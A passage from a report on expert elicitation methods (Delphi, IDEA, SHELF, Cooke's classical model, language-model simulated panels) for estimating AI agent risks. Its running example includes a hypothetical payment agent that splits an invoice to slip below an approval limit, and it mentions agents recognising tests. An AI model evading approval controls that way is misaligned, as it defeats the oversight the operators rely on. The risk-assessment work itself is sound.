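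The best evidence that banks understate risk comes from other parts of banking. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that in the quarter after a bank's equity capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported risk levels substantially more often. Other researchers have found that banks' internal credit models systematically underestimated default rates. Researchers can soon check such estimates against actual trading losses and loan defaults, but nobody can do that for a loss expected once in 400 years. The studies therefore show that banks respond to the incentive, but not how much people understate risk in scenario workshops.

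Even this indirect evidence seems to be missing for staff at AI developers. They have a clear motive to give low estimates, since a high one could delay a release that colleagues have worked on for months, and employees who own shares in the company could lose money. But other incentives favour high estimates. A safety team may want a larger budget, and an outside security expert may sell protection against the attack under discussion.

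Breaking a scenario into parts can make shading harder to notice. In the invented misalignment chain, the frequency of large losses was one in 100 years. If staff lowered each of the last three inputs by 20%, no single change would look unreasonable, but the frequency would fall to about one in 195 years.

### A rule that rewards honest estimates

Regulators could try to change the incentive itself. Migueis (2017), in *Forward-looking and Incentive-compatible Operational Risk Capital Framework*, proposes a rule under which an honest estimate gives a bank the lowest capital requirement on average. The bank reports r, its estimate of the 95% quantile of annual losses, and holds that amount as capital. If the actual loss x turns out to be higher, the bank must hold 20 times the excess as additional capital afterwards:

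total capital = r + 20 × max(x − r, 0).

Raising its estimate r by $1 costs the bank $1 of capital for certain and saves it $20 if the loss exceeds r. If the chance of such a loss is above 5%, the expected saving is more than $1 and the bank gains by raising r, while if the chance is below 5%, the bank gains by lowering r. The bank therefore minimizes its expected cost by reporting the true 95% quantile.

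Migueis doubles both terms for safety and, in one version, limits how quickly the penalty can build up. In simulations of that version for a hypothetical bank, honest reporting led to average capital of $8.3bn. Reporting the 90% quantile instead raised this to $9.0bn, and the 98% quantile to $9.2bn.

The rule is much less useful for a single rare failure. In the duplicate-payment example, slightly more than 95% of years have no event, so the true 95% quantile is zero. A bank could accurately report zero without giving any information about the size of a severe loss. Using the 99.9% quantile would require a multiplier of 1,000, so a loss $100m above the estimate would lead to $100bn of extra capital. Migueis considers such extreme quantiles too uncertain for this use. The rule also assumes that the bank cares as much about next year's capital as this year's. A bank that would rather save capital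 now would still have a reason to report too little, and so would a young AI company that might not exist when the penalty came due.

### Four ways to run the group

Suppose four people estimate how often the payment agent will pay out more than $10m between daily reviews. The head of payments thinks once in 500 years, and two colleagues think once in 100. An engineer thinks once in 20 years, after seeing the agent split a large invoice into payments below the approval limit during a test.

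In an **open workshop**, people state their estimates aloud and discuss them until they settle on a number. If the head of payments speaks first and says once in 500 years, the two colleagues may move towards that figure, and the engineer may decide that one odd test result isn't worth mentioning. The facilitator might then record once in 300 years as the view of all four. The workshop is quick and lets people question one another, but the record doesn't show what each person thought beforehand.

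The **Delphi method** keeps the experts apart. Each person sends an estimate and reasons to a coordinator, who returns a summary without names. The experts then revise their estimates, and the coordinator may repeat the process. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) automates the method with language models. A mediator summarises the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement and disagreement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants saw charts of the group's ratings together with the anonymous reasons.

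The head of payments would learn about the split invoice from the others' reasons, without knowing who had reported it. The median alone, once in 100 years, would show that others disagreed but not why. The main drawback is that nobody can easily ask a follow-up question, such as whether the tested agent had the same approval rules as the one in use.

The **IDEA protocol** includes a group discussion, but experts make their estimates privately both before and after it. They first answer alone, often using the four-step question. The facilitator then shows them all the answers, usually under code names, and leads a discussion of why they differ. The experts then revise their estimates alone, and the analyst combines them. The engineer can explain the test and answer questions about it during the discussion. The two colleagues can then change their estimates to once in 40 years without publicly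 contradicting the head of payments.

The **Sheffield method (SHELF)**, which Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed, also begins with private estimates. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, displays the curves together and leads a discussion. The group then agrees on one distribution. To make this easier, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing the estimates and hearing the discussion. The experts can then agree on a fair summary without having to change their own minds.

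| Method | What it hides | What the experts share | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open workshop | Usually nothing | Estimates and reasons, with names | One number the group accepts |
| Delphi | Who gave each answer | A summary and, ideally, anonymous reasons | Median, average or spread of the last round |
| IDEA | First estimates until everyone has answered, and who gave each revised estimate | First estimates, reasons and a live discussion | Average of the revised private estimates |
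| SHELF | First estimates until everyone has answered | Individual distributions, reasons and a live discussion | One distribution the group agrees on |

The last step of SHELF brings back some of the risk that experts defer to each other, because the group has to agree in the open. It can also hide a split. If half the panel believes a failure happens once in 10 years and the other half once in 1,000, a narrow curve around once in 100 years would represent neither view. A facilitator could get the group to agree on a wide curve or one with two peaks, but only if the facilitator notices the split and the group accepts it.

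### Which method is most accurate

In 1999, Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. These results favour Delphi, though the procedure varied between studies and many of them used students as participants.

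A later experiment found a smaller difference. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) assigned 227 people to ordinary meetings, Delphi or one of two other methods, and asked ten factual questions with percentage answers. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than the meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. But the experiment gave no participant special information, so it could not test the main advantage of discussion, which is that people can share what the others don't know, such as an engineer's knowledge of a failed test.

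Tests of the IDEA protocol generally compare the same people's answers before and after discussion, and the later answers tend to be better. Some of that gain may come from thinking about the question a second time, as in Herzog and Hertwig's experiment. Few trials have compared SHELF with the alternatives.

Researchers also need questions whose answers they can look up or will soon learn, so these trials provide little evidence about estimates of an event expected once in 100 years. The evidence for collecting separate estimates is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of discussing them. IDEA still seems the best fit for AI agents, because only one engineer may know about a new failure, and the others need to question that engineer without having to agree in public.

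### SaferAI's human panel

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol for its ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had a strong record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine accepted. The researchers call these nine a convenience sample. People who agree to spend weeks estimating harm from AI may be more worried about it than those who decline.

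SaferAI gave the experts background figures, advice on forecasting and short calibration exercises. Each expert then worked alone, giving up to 50 estimates per round, one for each factor at each level of AI ability. Each estimate used the four-step question, so a round required up to 200 numbers as well as written reasons.

The experts then met online to discuss where they disagreed. Superforecasters ran the meeting and questioned the experts' reasoning. The experts then worked alone again to make their second and final estimates, which SaferAI's simulation combined without requiring the group to agree. One scenario could take up to a month of part-time work. To save time, the researchers did not ask about steps that had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

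#### Confidence and distance from the group

Murray and colleagues tested whether experts were less certain when their answers were unusual. For each estimate, they measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. They calculated the correlation between the two for each expert. A high correlation means the expert gave wider ranges when further from the group.

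The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts' uncertainty was therefore almost unrelated to how much they differed from their colleagues. According to the study, these experts may be systematically overconfident or underconfident, but the whole group could also be wrong.

An expert with good private information has a reason to be confident while disagreeing with the group, so a low correlation isn't necessarily a fault. Rewarding a high correlation could encourage experts to defer to the group. A correlation may also result from differences in scale. Estimates of damage in millions of dollars will usually have wider ranges and larger distances from the group than estimates of a few dozen gangs. If the calculation mixes such estimates, an expert who ignores the group could still score well. Using ratios instead of differences would reduce this problem.

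#### Where the experts disagreed

Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

The experts' closer agreement on probabilities than on quantities may not mean that they knew more about the probabilities. A 74% chance of success can rise by a factor of at most 1.35, whereas the number of gangs could rise from 10 to 20 or 200. Some of the agreement could also come from the experts having seen the same baseline figures, which one specialist had reviewed. A developer planning a second panel should probably spend more of the discussion on quantities, because disagreement about them can change the total more.

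One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, which the study attributes to the expert apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of AI ability, although more capable AI should normally increase the risk. The second expert may have concluded that the factor doesn't depend on AI, or may have been tired. An online form could flag both patterns immediately and ask the expert to confirm or explain the answer.

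The panel shows that security specialists can complete an elicitation this demanding, but not whether discussion made their estimates more accurate, because nobody knows the true values for attackers with each level of AI.

### What AI developers should adopt

Collecting private estimates before the discussion is the easiest practice to justify. It takes little effort, records what each expert thought before hearing the others, and reduces deference, whether the subject is a payment error or a misaligned agent. The final estimates should be private too, or a senior manager can still sway them late in the discussion. Estimates also have to be private from the experts' employer, because an engineer may still shade the answer if a manager can look up the name behind a code.

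Written reasons let a panel distinguish new evidence from a confident assertion. Rae and Alexander recommend that groups share information as well as estimates, hear minority views, and give people time to reflect before revising. For the payment agent, the facilitator could circulate the engineer's test result anonymously before the meeting. Developers may worry, as banks do, that frank reasons could become evidence in a lawsuit. Deciding in advance who will keep the full record is therefore more important, because otherwise the most worrying reasons may be the least likely to be written down.

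Outside facilitators can help with both deference and shading if they are independent of the people who want the release. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS required the unit that ran a bank's risk model to be independent of its business lines, and paid particular attention to whom the unit reported to. The European Union's rules also required the unit's budget to come from the risk management side, not from a business unit. An AI developer could apply the same test to an elicitation team. A facilitator who reports to the head of product is not independent, and hiring a consultant changes little if the company can choose a different one after an inconvenient result.

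Panels that mix employees and outside experts are desirable but harder to assemble. Outsiders reduce the effect of any understatement by employees but don't remove it. If three of nine experts understate a frequency by a factor of ten, the group's geometric mean still falls by a factor of about two. Outsiders also bring different information. Comparing the two groups' private estimates can reveal a problem, but a gap doesn't prove bad faith, because employees may know about a control that outsiders don't.

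Murray and colleagues found that few people know both AI and a particular field of risk well. A developer could divide the questions, asking payments specialists how often staff would detect a harmful act and AI researchers how often an agent would attempt one. But SaferAI's simulation could then not draw every factor from the same expert, so it might understate the chance that all the factors are bad at once. The panel would need to estimate separately any causes that the factors share.

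**Published disagreement** is the practice developers are most likely to resist, which is why it would be valuable. A board that sees only "once in 100 years" can't tell whether the experts agreed or gave answers ranging from once in 20 to once in 500. Publishing the individual estimates under code names, with the main reasons, would let outsiders challenge the numbers and the choice of experts. Some details, such as how an agent got around a control, could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, which here could mean giving the full record to a regulator or independent evaluator and a version without those details to the public. The public version should still include the engineer's estimate of once in 20 years and enough of the reasoning to show why the head of payments might be wrong.

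## Weighting experts by their calibration

A board that sees all the estimates for the payment agent must decide how much to trust each one. The head of payments expects a loss above $10m once in 500 years, and the engineer expects one every 20 years. Equal weighting assumes they are equally good judges of the risk. Seniority is a poor way to choose between them. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, note that one person sometimes beats the group's average, but age, experience and peers' opinions rarely predict who.

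Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues developed the best-known alternative, the classical model, in the late 1980s. Experts answer the target questions, which the analyst wants answered, along with seed questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the target questions.

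### The calibration score

The expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert's quantiles are accurate, about one of the true values for 20 seed questions should fall in the lowest interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest.

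Some departure from this pattern is expected by chance, so the model measures how surprising an expert's departure is. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give an example with ten questions. If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, there is a 7% chance that three or more true values fall outside them, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more.

The full score uses all four intervals. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the calculation. Let p be the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and s the shares the analyst observes. The relative entropy between them is:

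D = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

It is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they diverge. For M seeds and an expert with accurate quantiles, 2M × D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is a p-value, the chance that such an expert would do at least this badly by luck:

C = P(χ² ≥ 2M × D).

Here are the results for two hypothetical experts who each answer 20 seeds:

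| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | D | 2M × D | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.0056 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.511 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

For expert B, half the true values fell in the outer two intervals and half in the middle two, so:

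D = 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45) = 0.511.

B expected two of the 20 true values to fall outside the 90% ranges, but ten did. Someone with accurate quantiles would do this badly only about once in 7,000 attempts.

The score penalises ranges that are too narrow much more than ranges that are too wide. An expert whose ranges were so wide that all 20 true values fell in the middle two intervals, ten in each, would still score 0.24. The model therefore needs a second measure to favour experts whose answers are precise enough to use.

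### The information score

The information score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one that spreads probability evenly over all the values in play. The analyst finds the lowest and highest values among the experts' quantiles and the true answer, then usually extends that range by 10% at each end. For a percentage, the range can simply run from 0 to 100. If rₖ is the fraction of the range that falls in interval k, the score for one question is:

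I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ).

The analyst averages this over the seeds. If the answers span several orders of magnitude, as estimates of rare failures often do, the analyst first takes logarithms of all the values.

Suppose a seed asks for a percentage, and expert A answers 30, 50 and 70. The four intervals then cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, and the information score is:

0.10 × ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.90 × ln(0.45/0.20) = 0.55.

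Expert B answers 40, 50 and 60. This range is half as wide and scores 1.15, about twice as much.

### Why narrow ranges cannot rescue expert B

The model multiplies the two scores. If these answers are typical of all 20 seeds, A's combined score is 0.97 × 0.55 = 0.54, while B's is about 0.00016. Dividing each by the total gives A 99.97% of the weight and B 0.03%.

B could not realistically make up the difference by giving an even narrower range. Answers of 49.9, 50 and 50.1 would make B's range 200 times narrower than A's, but B's information score would rise only to 5.3, because it depends on the logarithm of the width. Even if B's calibration score stayed the same, B would get less than 0.2% of the weight. B would need an information score of about 3,900 to match A. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores in real panels typically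 differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

### The cut-off and the final weights

Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, α, get no weight at all:

weight before scaling = C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise.

The cut-off is there partly because, with it and over a large number of seeds, experts get their highest expected score only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine the value of α. An analyst can fix it at 0.05 or 0.01, or can try each expert's score as the cut-off. In the second case, the analyst scores each resulting combination on the seeds as if it were an extra expert, and keeps the cut-off whose combination scores best. Cooke notes that this search typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

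Most of the panel may get no weight, but Cooke points out that these experts still help to set the range of possible values and that the record keeps their reasons. An analyst can also use item weights, which replace each expert's average information score with their score on each question, so experts who give a wide range on one question lose influence only on that question.

The analyst then averages the experts' whole distributions using these weights. SaferAI's simulation does this with equal weights by picking an expert at random for each draw, so performance weighting would only require changing the chance of picking each expert. Averaging the quantiles instead would be a mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

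### Evidence from past panels

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 professional studies with panels of four to 21 experts and between seven and 17 seed questions. The experts were generally poor at stating their own uncertainty. Only 87 of about 320 scored above 0.05 for calibration, more than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. But about two-thirds of the panels had at least two experts who scored above 0.05.

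Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. This is a weak test, because the analysts used the same seeds to set the weights and to judge them. In a harder test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seeds, compared the methods on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the chance of a result this one-sided would be about one in 1,000.

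*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42. Cooke invented the model and took part in all these analyses. Performance weighting also did better in 45 of 62 studies in an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and two colleagues, without Cooke.

In a study of the North American Great Lakes, nine specialists estimated how much harm invasive species from ships had done to fishing and water supplies. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Combining their estimates with equal weights gave a calibration score of 0.044, while weighting them by performance, which used only two of the nine experts, gave 0.93. The two combinations had similar median estimates of the harm, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider.

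Weighting experts by performance also improves single best guesses. Cooke and colleagues compared about 570 predictions with the true values. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 65% larger than using the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 46% larger than using the median of the equally weighted one. An analyst who collects full distributions and averages them equally would therefore get most of the improvement without any seed questions.

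### The out-of-sample penalty

On new questions, performance-weighted combinations are less well calibrated than equally weighted ones. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score on the held-out seed questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Their combined score was still higher because they were much more informative. In the 33 earlier studies, their information score was about double that of equal weighting, which roughly corresponds to a 90% range half as wide.

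Neither average is bad, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The comparison depends on how much the user values precision. A company choosing between two controls may well accept slightly worse calibration for a much narrower range. A regulator who wants to know whether a catastrophic loss is plausible should be more reluctant, because narrowing the range could exclude the outcome the regulator is worried about.

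Critics have also tested the model by removing one seed at a time, setting the weights with the remaining seeds and predicting the removed one. Some of these tests found no significant advantage over equal weighting. Colson and Cooke reply that the procedure is biased against the model. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and their average is 50%. But removing one tail leaves more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted average gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. The reverse happens when a head is removed, so the method would look worse than it is on all ten tosses.

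### Too few seeds

With ten seeds, an analyst expects an average of only half a true value in each outer interval. Cooke acknowledges that ten seeds can identify only large differences between experts. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions. They also warn against giving much importance to differences between good scores. In their example, two experts give the same 90% ranges for ten seeds, but four of one expert's medians happen to equal the true values. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because of how the model counts a value that falls on a boundary. Hanea and Nane consider both well calibrated, but the weighting formula would give the higher-scoring expert roughly twice as much weight.

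The choice of a few seed questions can also determine which experts receive any weight. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When they set the weights using different selections of 13 questions, eight of the experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100%.

High scorers may simply be lucky. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, so that each "scrambled expert" had a random mixture of the panel's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panels should have scored about the same as the scrambled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the real average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions, which should happen by chance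 in only two or three panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that about one panel in five might have had no real differences between its experts.

This is good evidence that some people are consistently better than others at answering the seed questions, but weaker evidence about the target questions, because the shuffled answers all came from seed questions. Experts who know a lot about existing payment errors will beat the scrambled panels even if they know little about new agent failures.

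### Seeds that test the wrong skill

General knowledge questions make poor seeds. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better on them than other people, and that the results don't predict how well experts answer questions in their own field. Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that are on the same subject as the target questions and that will be answered shortly after the elicitation. Past results that the experts haven't seen are an acceptable substitute, with past results from a neighbouring subject as a last resort.

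The Great Lakes study had nearly ideal seed questions. The researchers asked experts to estimate fish catches, spending on sport fishing and water users' costs for 2006, before government agencies had published the figures. Some of the target questions were about the same quantities in 2025.

The format of the seeds also matters. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were good at estimating quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together. An expert's performance on a seed about the number of blocked payments is therefore weak evidence of how well they can judge how often two controls will fail on the same day.

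Even with suitable seeds, weighting may not improve the estimates. Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to estimates for the Great Barrier Reef that an earlier panel had made with the IDEA protocol, and found that weighting could improve IDEA's results but was not guaranteed to. They think the model is mainly valuable because it lets the analyst check which combination performs best, even if that is equal weighting.

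### A bank's operational losses

In the Delft master's thesis *Quantifying Operational Risk within Banks according to Basel II*, Bakker (2004) tried the model at a bank that held shares and bonds for its clients. The study covered conversions of securities and payments of interest and dividends. Ten employees attended one of two workshops, where they had 90 minutes of training and then took up to an hour to answer the questions.

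Bakker took 16 seeds from the bank's loss database, eight for each service. The 19 target questions were about similar matters, such as how many manual errors staff corrected in a month and how long each correction took. This setting favoured the method because the experts dealt with such errors daily.

Only one of the ten experts had a calibration score above 0.05, at 0.15. The next best scored 0.003, and the other eight scored about 0.0001 or less. The best expert received 96% of the weight and the second best received the rest.

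| Combination | Calibration score | Information score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Performance weights | 0.43 | 0.76 |

The equal-weight combination did well even though nine of its ten experts failed the test individually. Their ranges were too narrow but lay in different places, so together they covered most of the true values. Performance weighting mainly made the result more precise, and it had an advantage in the comparison because it was scored on the same seed questions that set its weights.

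Expertise was also narrow. One employee scored about 0.00000004 on conversions but 0.19 on interest and dividend payments, which tied for the best on that service. If one person's scores can differ this much between two tasks in the same department, it would be risky to assume that someone good at estimating payment errors is also good at estimating agent failures.

Bakker then calculated the loss that the two services together would exceed in only one year out of 1,000. The weights were the same each time, but the answer depended on how Bakker extended the distributions beyond the experts' 95% quantiles:

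| Assumption about the tail | 99.9% annual loss |
| --- | --- |
| Default setting of the standard software | €390m |
| Pareto distribution, which has a long tail | €38.8m |
| Taylor expansion, an extrapolation from the curve below the 95% quantile | €11.1m |

The bank's gross income was only about €100m a year, and the simplest Basel formula would have required €15m of capital. Bakker rightly considered €390m absurd. The software had spread the last 5% of probability up to a limit just beyond the highest value any expert had named. For at least one question, that limit came from an expert with no weight, so this person's opinion still affected the tail of the distribution, even though the cut-off had removed it from the middle.

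Bakker also warned that experts who want to influence the bank's capital could answer the seed questions honestly but bias their answers to the target questions. The scoring rule rewards honesty only on questions the analyst can score. Bakker recommended hiding the seed questions among the others, which makes such manipulation harder, although staff who know the loss database might still recognise them.

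### Testing estimates of rare events

The classical model works best for quantities such as a number of errors or an amount of money. It also has a version for the probabilities of events, but Hanea and Nane note that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seeds.

Suppose an expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance, but the true rate is 3%. The expert expects one event, and the chance of seeing at most one is:

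0.97^100 + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97^99 = 0.05 + 0.15, or about 19%.

The expert would therefore have a respectable record about a fifth of the time, despite understating the risk by a factor of three. An analyst would need about 500 such events to tell a rate of 1% from a rate of 3%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% would take about 5,000, which is more questions than any panel will answer.

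Seed questions about quantities have a similar limit in the tail. If an expert's quantiles are accurate, 20 seeds should produce, on average, one true value above the 95% quantile and only 0.4 above the 98% quantile, which determined the 99.9% loss from duplicate payments. The seeds can therefore show that an expert's ordinary ranges are too narrow, but they contain almost no information about the extremes. Analysts have to score experts on more common outcomes and assume that the skill carries over to rare ones.

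### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people forecast both events of the next few years and the risk of extinction by 2100. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-run forecasts that had come due and found no significant relationship between a person's accuracy on them and that person's estimates of long-run risk.

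Weighting participants by short-run accuracy would therefore have done little to settle the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters, whose median estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI differed roughly eightfold. This test, the largest so far, gives no support for using track records to decide which group to believe. Short-run accuracy could still be useful for judging long-run risks, since nobody knows the true risk and a modest relationship could be hard to detect.

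The results on AI progress were worse, because almost everyone underestimated it. The institute looked at four outcomes that had already happened: three AI benchmark scores and a gold-medal performance by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance and the subject experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Performance weighting would have favoured the subject experts on these questions, but the combined forecast would still have been much too low.

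In its 2025 study of biological risk, the institute found a similar error among people who knew the subject well. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put this at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected no model to do so until after 2030. SecureBio, a testing organisation, compared OpenAI's o3 with such teams and found that the model had probably reached that level by April 2025.

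By their own reasoning, the experts' current estimate should have been about five times higher. They were wrong about what AI could already do, which a seed question can test. Their estimate that the capability would multiply the risk by five is much harder to test, and correcting the date the capability arrived provides no evidence about it.

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly close, but forecasters expected the leading AI companies' revenue to be a little over half the actual figure. People who predict AI capabilities well can still misjudge how widely AI will be used, and the number of agent failures depends on both.

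For a panel on AI agents, seed questions may be more useful as a check on the whole group than as a way to rank its members. If eight out of nine experts underestimate next month's test results, the analyst has found a shared error that averaging would have hidden. The experts should then learn about current systems and revise their estimates before anyone calculates weights.

### Usable seeds for agent failures

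Each uncertain input in the earlier misalignment chain needs its own seeds, since Bakker's results suggest that skill at one may not carry over to another. A panel on the payment agent could use questions like these:

| What the panel must judge | Possible seed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often agents attempt harmful acts | Share of runs in which the next model version attempts a prohibited payment in a named test | The agent may recognise the test |
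| How often controls stop them | Number of payments the approval rule blocks next month per 100,000 sessions | Most will be honest mistakes |
| How often staff miss them | Share of 50 planted false records that the finance team finds in next month's exercise | Staff may be unusually alert |
| How common reported failures are | Number of agent incidents that a public database adds next quarter | Depends on reporting as well as on failures |
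| How large losses become | Largest unrecovered payment error last year at a partner bank that has kept the figure private | Staff caused it, not an agent |

For misuse, suitable seed questions might include the number of victims that ransomware gangs name on their websites next quarter, or the share of a new set of hacking tasks that a forthcoming model completes. These are close to the inputs in SaferAI's model. Its nine experts already provided up to 50 estimates in each round, so 20 seed questions would add substantially to their work. It would probably be worth asking fewer target questions to learn whether the experts' ranges can be trusted.

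The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, which is difficult to arrange for AI. If all 20 seeds are test results for the same new model, one unexpected jump in ability could put most of the true values above everyone's 95% quantile. Twenty seeds with a pairwise correlation of 0.3 contain about as much information as three independent ones, by the formula used earlier for experts' errors. The analyst should therefore draw seeds from different developers, kinds of task and sources, and include some quantities, such as staff detection rates, that don't depend on the latest model.

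Seeds must also be new to everyone on the panel. Employees of the developer may have seen early test results, which would make them look better calibrated than they are. An outside evaluator could write the questions and keep the answers secret until all the experts had responded. Experts using the four-step question would have to give fixed quantiles instead, or the analyst would have to convert their ranges to quantiles, which requires extra assumptions. The panel should agree on the seeds, the cut-off and the weighting rule beforehand, so that nobody can change them after seeing whose estimates they favour.

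The payment agent shows how much depends on this choice. The head of payments estimates one large loss in 500 years, two colleagues one in 100, and the engineer one in 20. Suppose seeds about ordinary payment errors favour the head of payments, while seeds about agents' behaviour in tests favour the engineer. The invented weights below apply to the estimated frequencies:

| Weights | Head of payments | Each colleague | Engineer | Combined frequency |
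| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | One in 56 years |
| Set by payment seeds | 70% | 15% | 0% | One in 227 years |
| Set by agent seeds | 0% | 15% | 70% | One in 26 years |

The two sets of seeds give answers that differ by a factor of nearly nine, although no expert changed an estimate. Weighting by the payment seeds also excludes the engineer, the only person who has seen the agent split an invoice to get below the approval limit.

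It would therefore be better to weight the experts separately on each input than on the final frequency. The analyst could use payment seeds to weight their estimates of how often staff detect a harmful act, and agent seeds to weight their estimates of how often the agent attempts one. No seed closely resembles the share of undetected acts that cost more than $10m, so equal weights are easier to defend for that input. The analyst should publish the equal-weight result beside the weighted one, along with the seeds and each expert's scores under a code name. If the two results differ by a factor of four, as in the first two rows of the table, the board needs to know that the lower figure depends on skill at estimating ordinary payment errors.

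## Using language models as simulated experts

SaferAI's panel of security specialists spent weeks on a single ransomware scenario. Together, SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios need thousands of estimates, many of which will be out of date once developers release better models. Researchers in other fields have run elicitations on this scale, but slowly. *Scalable Delphi* cites a US study of five nuclear power plants, published in 1990, which took several hundred experts and several years.

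A simulated expert is a language model prompted to answer as a member of an expert panel. *Scalable Delphi*, which first appeared in February 2026, repeated SaferAI's ransomware elicitation with simulated experts in about 11 minutes. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. An analyst can therefore reword a question, add evidence and rerun the whole panel the same afternoon. However, the estimates are much better for some quantities than for others.

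### How a simulated panel works

The analyst starts by writing personas, which are short descriptions of the experts the model should imitate. For the ransomware scenario, these were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. One prompt contains the persona, an explanation of the Delphi method and the required form of the answer: a best estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. A second prompt contains the question and the evidence. The same model usually plays every expert, in separate conversations.

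The model also mediates between rounds. After the last round, the analyst takes the mean or median of the answers, or averages the full distributions.

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and divided each question into stages. The model broke a benchmark task into steps and rated their difficulty, then reasoned about what an AI system with that ability could do for an attacker. It gave a first estimate, worked out what the estimate's range implied, and then gave a final answer. Murray and colleagues tried a second round with group feedback but dropped it because it didn't noticeably improve the estimates. A security expert checked all the results for implausible values.

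For the payment agent, the evidence would include the approval rule, the daily review, the agent's permissions and any test results. If the agent once split an invoice to get below the approval limit and nobody wrote it down, none of the personas will have that information, but a human panel might include the engineer who saw it happen.

### Three tests

Nobody can check estimates of how AI will change ransomware attacks, so *Scalable Delphi* applies three tests that any reliable method should pass. It checks whether the estimates are accurate on similar questions with known answers, whether they improve when the panel gets more evidence, and whether they agree with those of human experts.

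To test the panel on questions with known answers, the researchers used three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents hack. They hid one agent's success rate, gave the panel the other agents' results and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. With GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panel's ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

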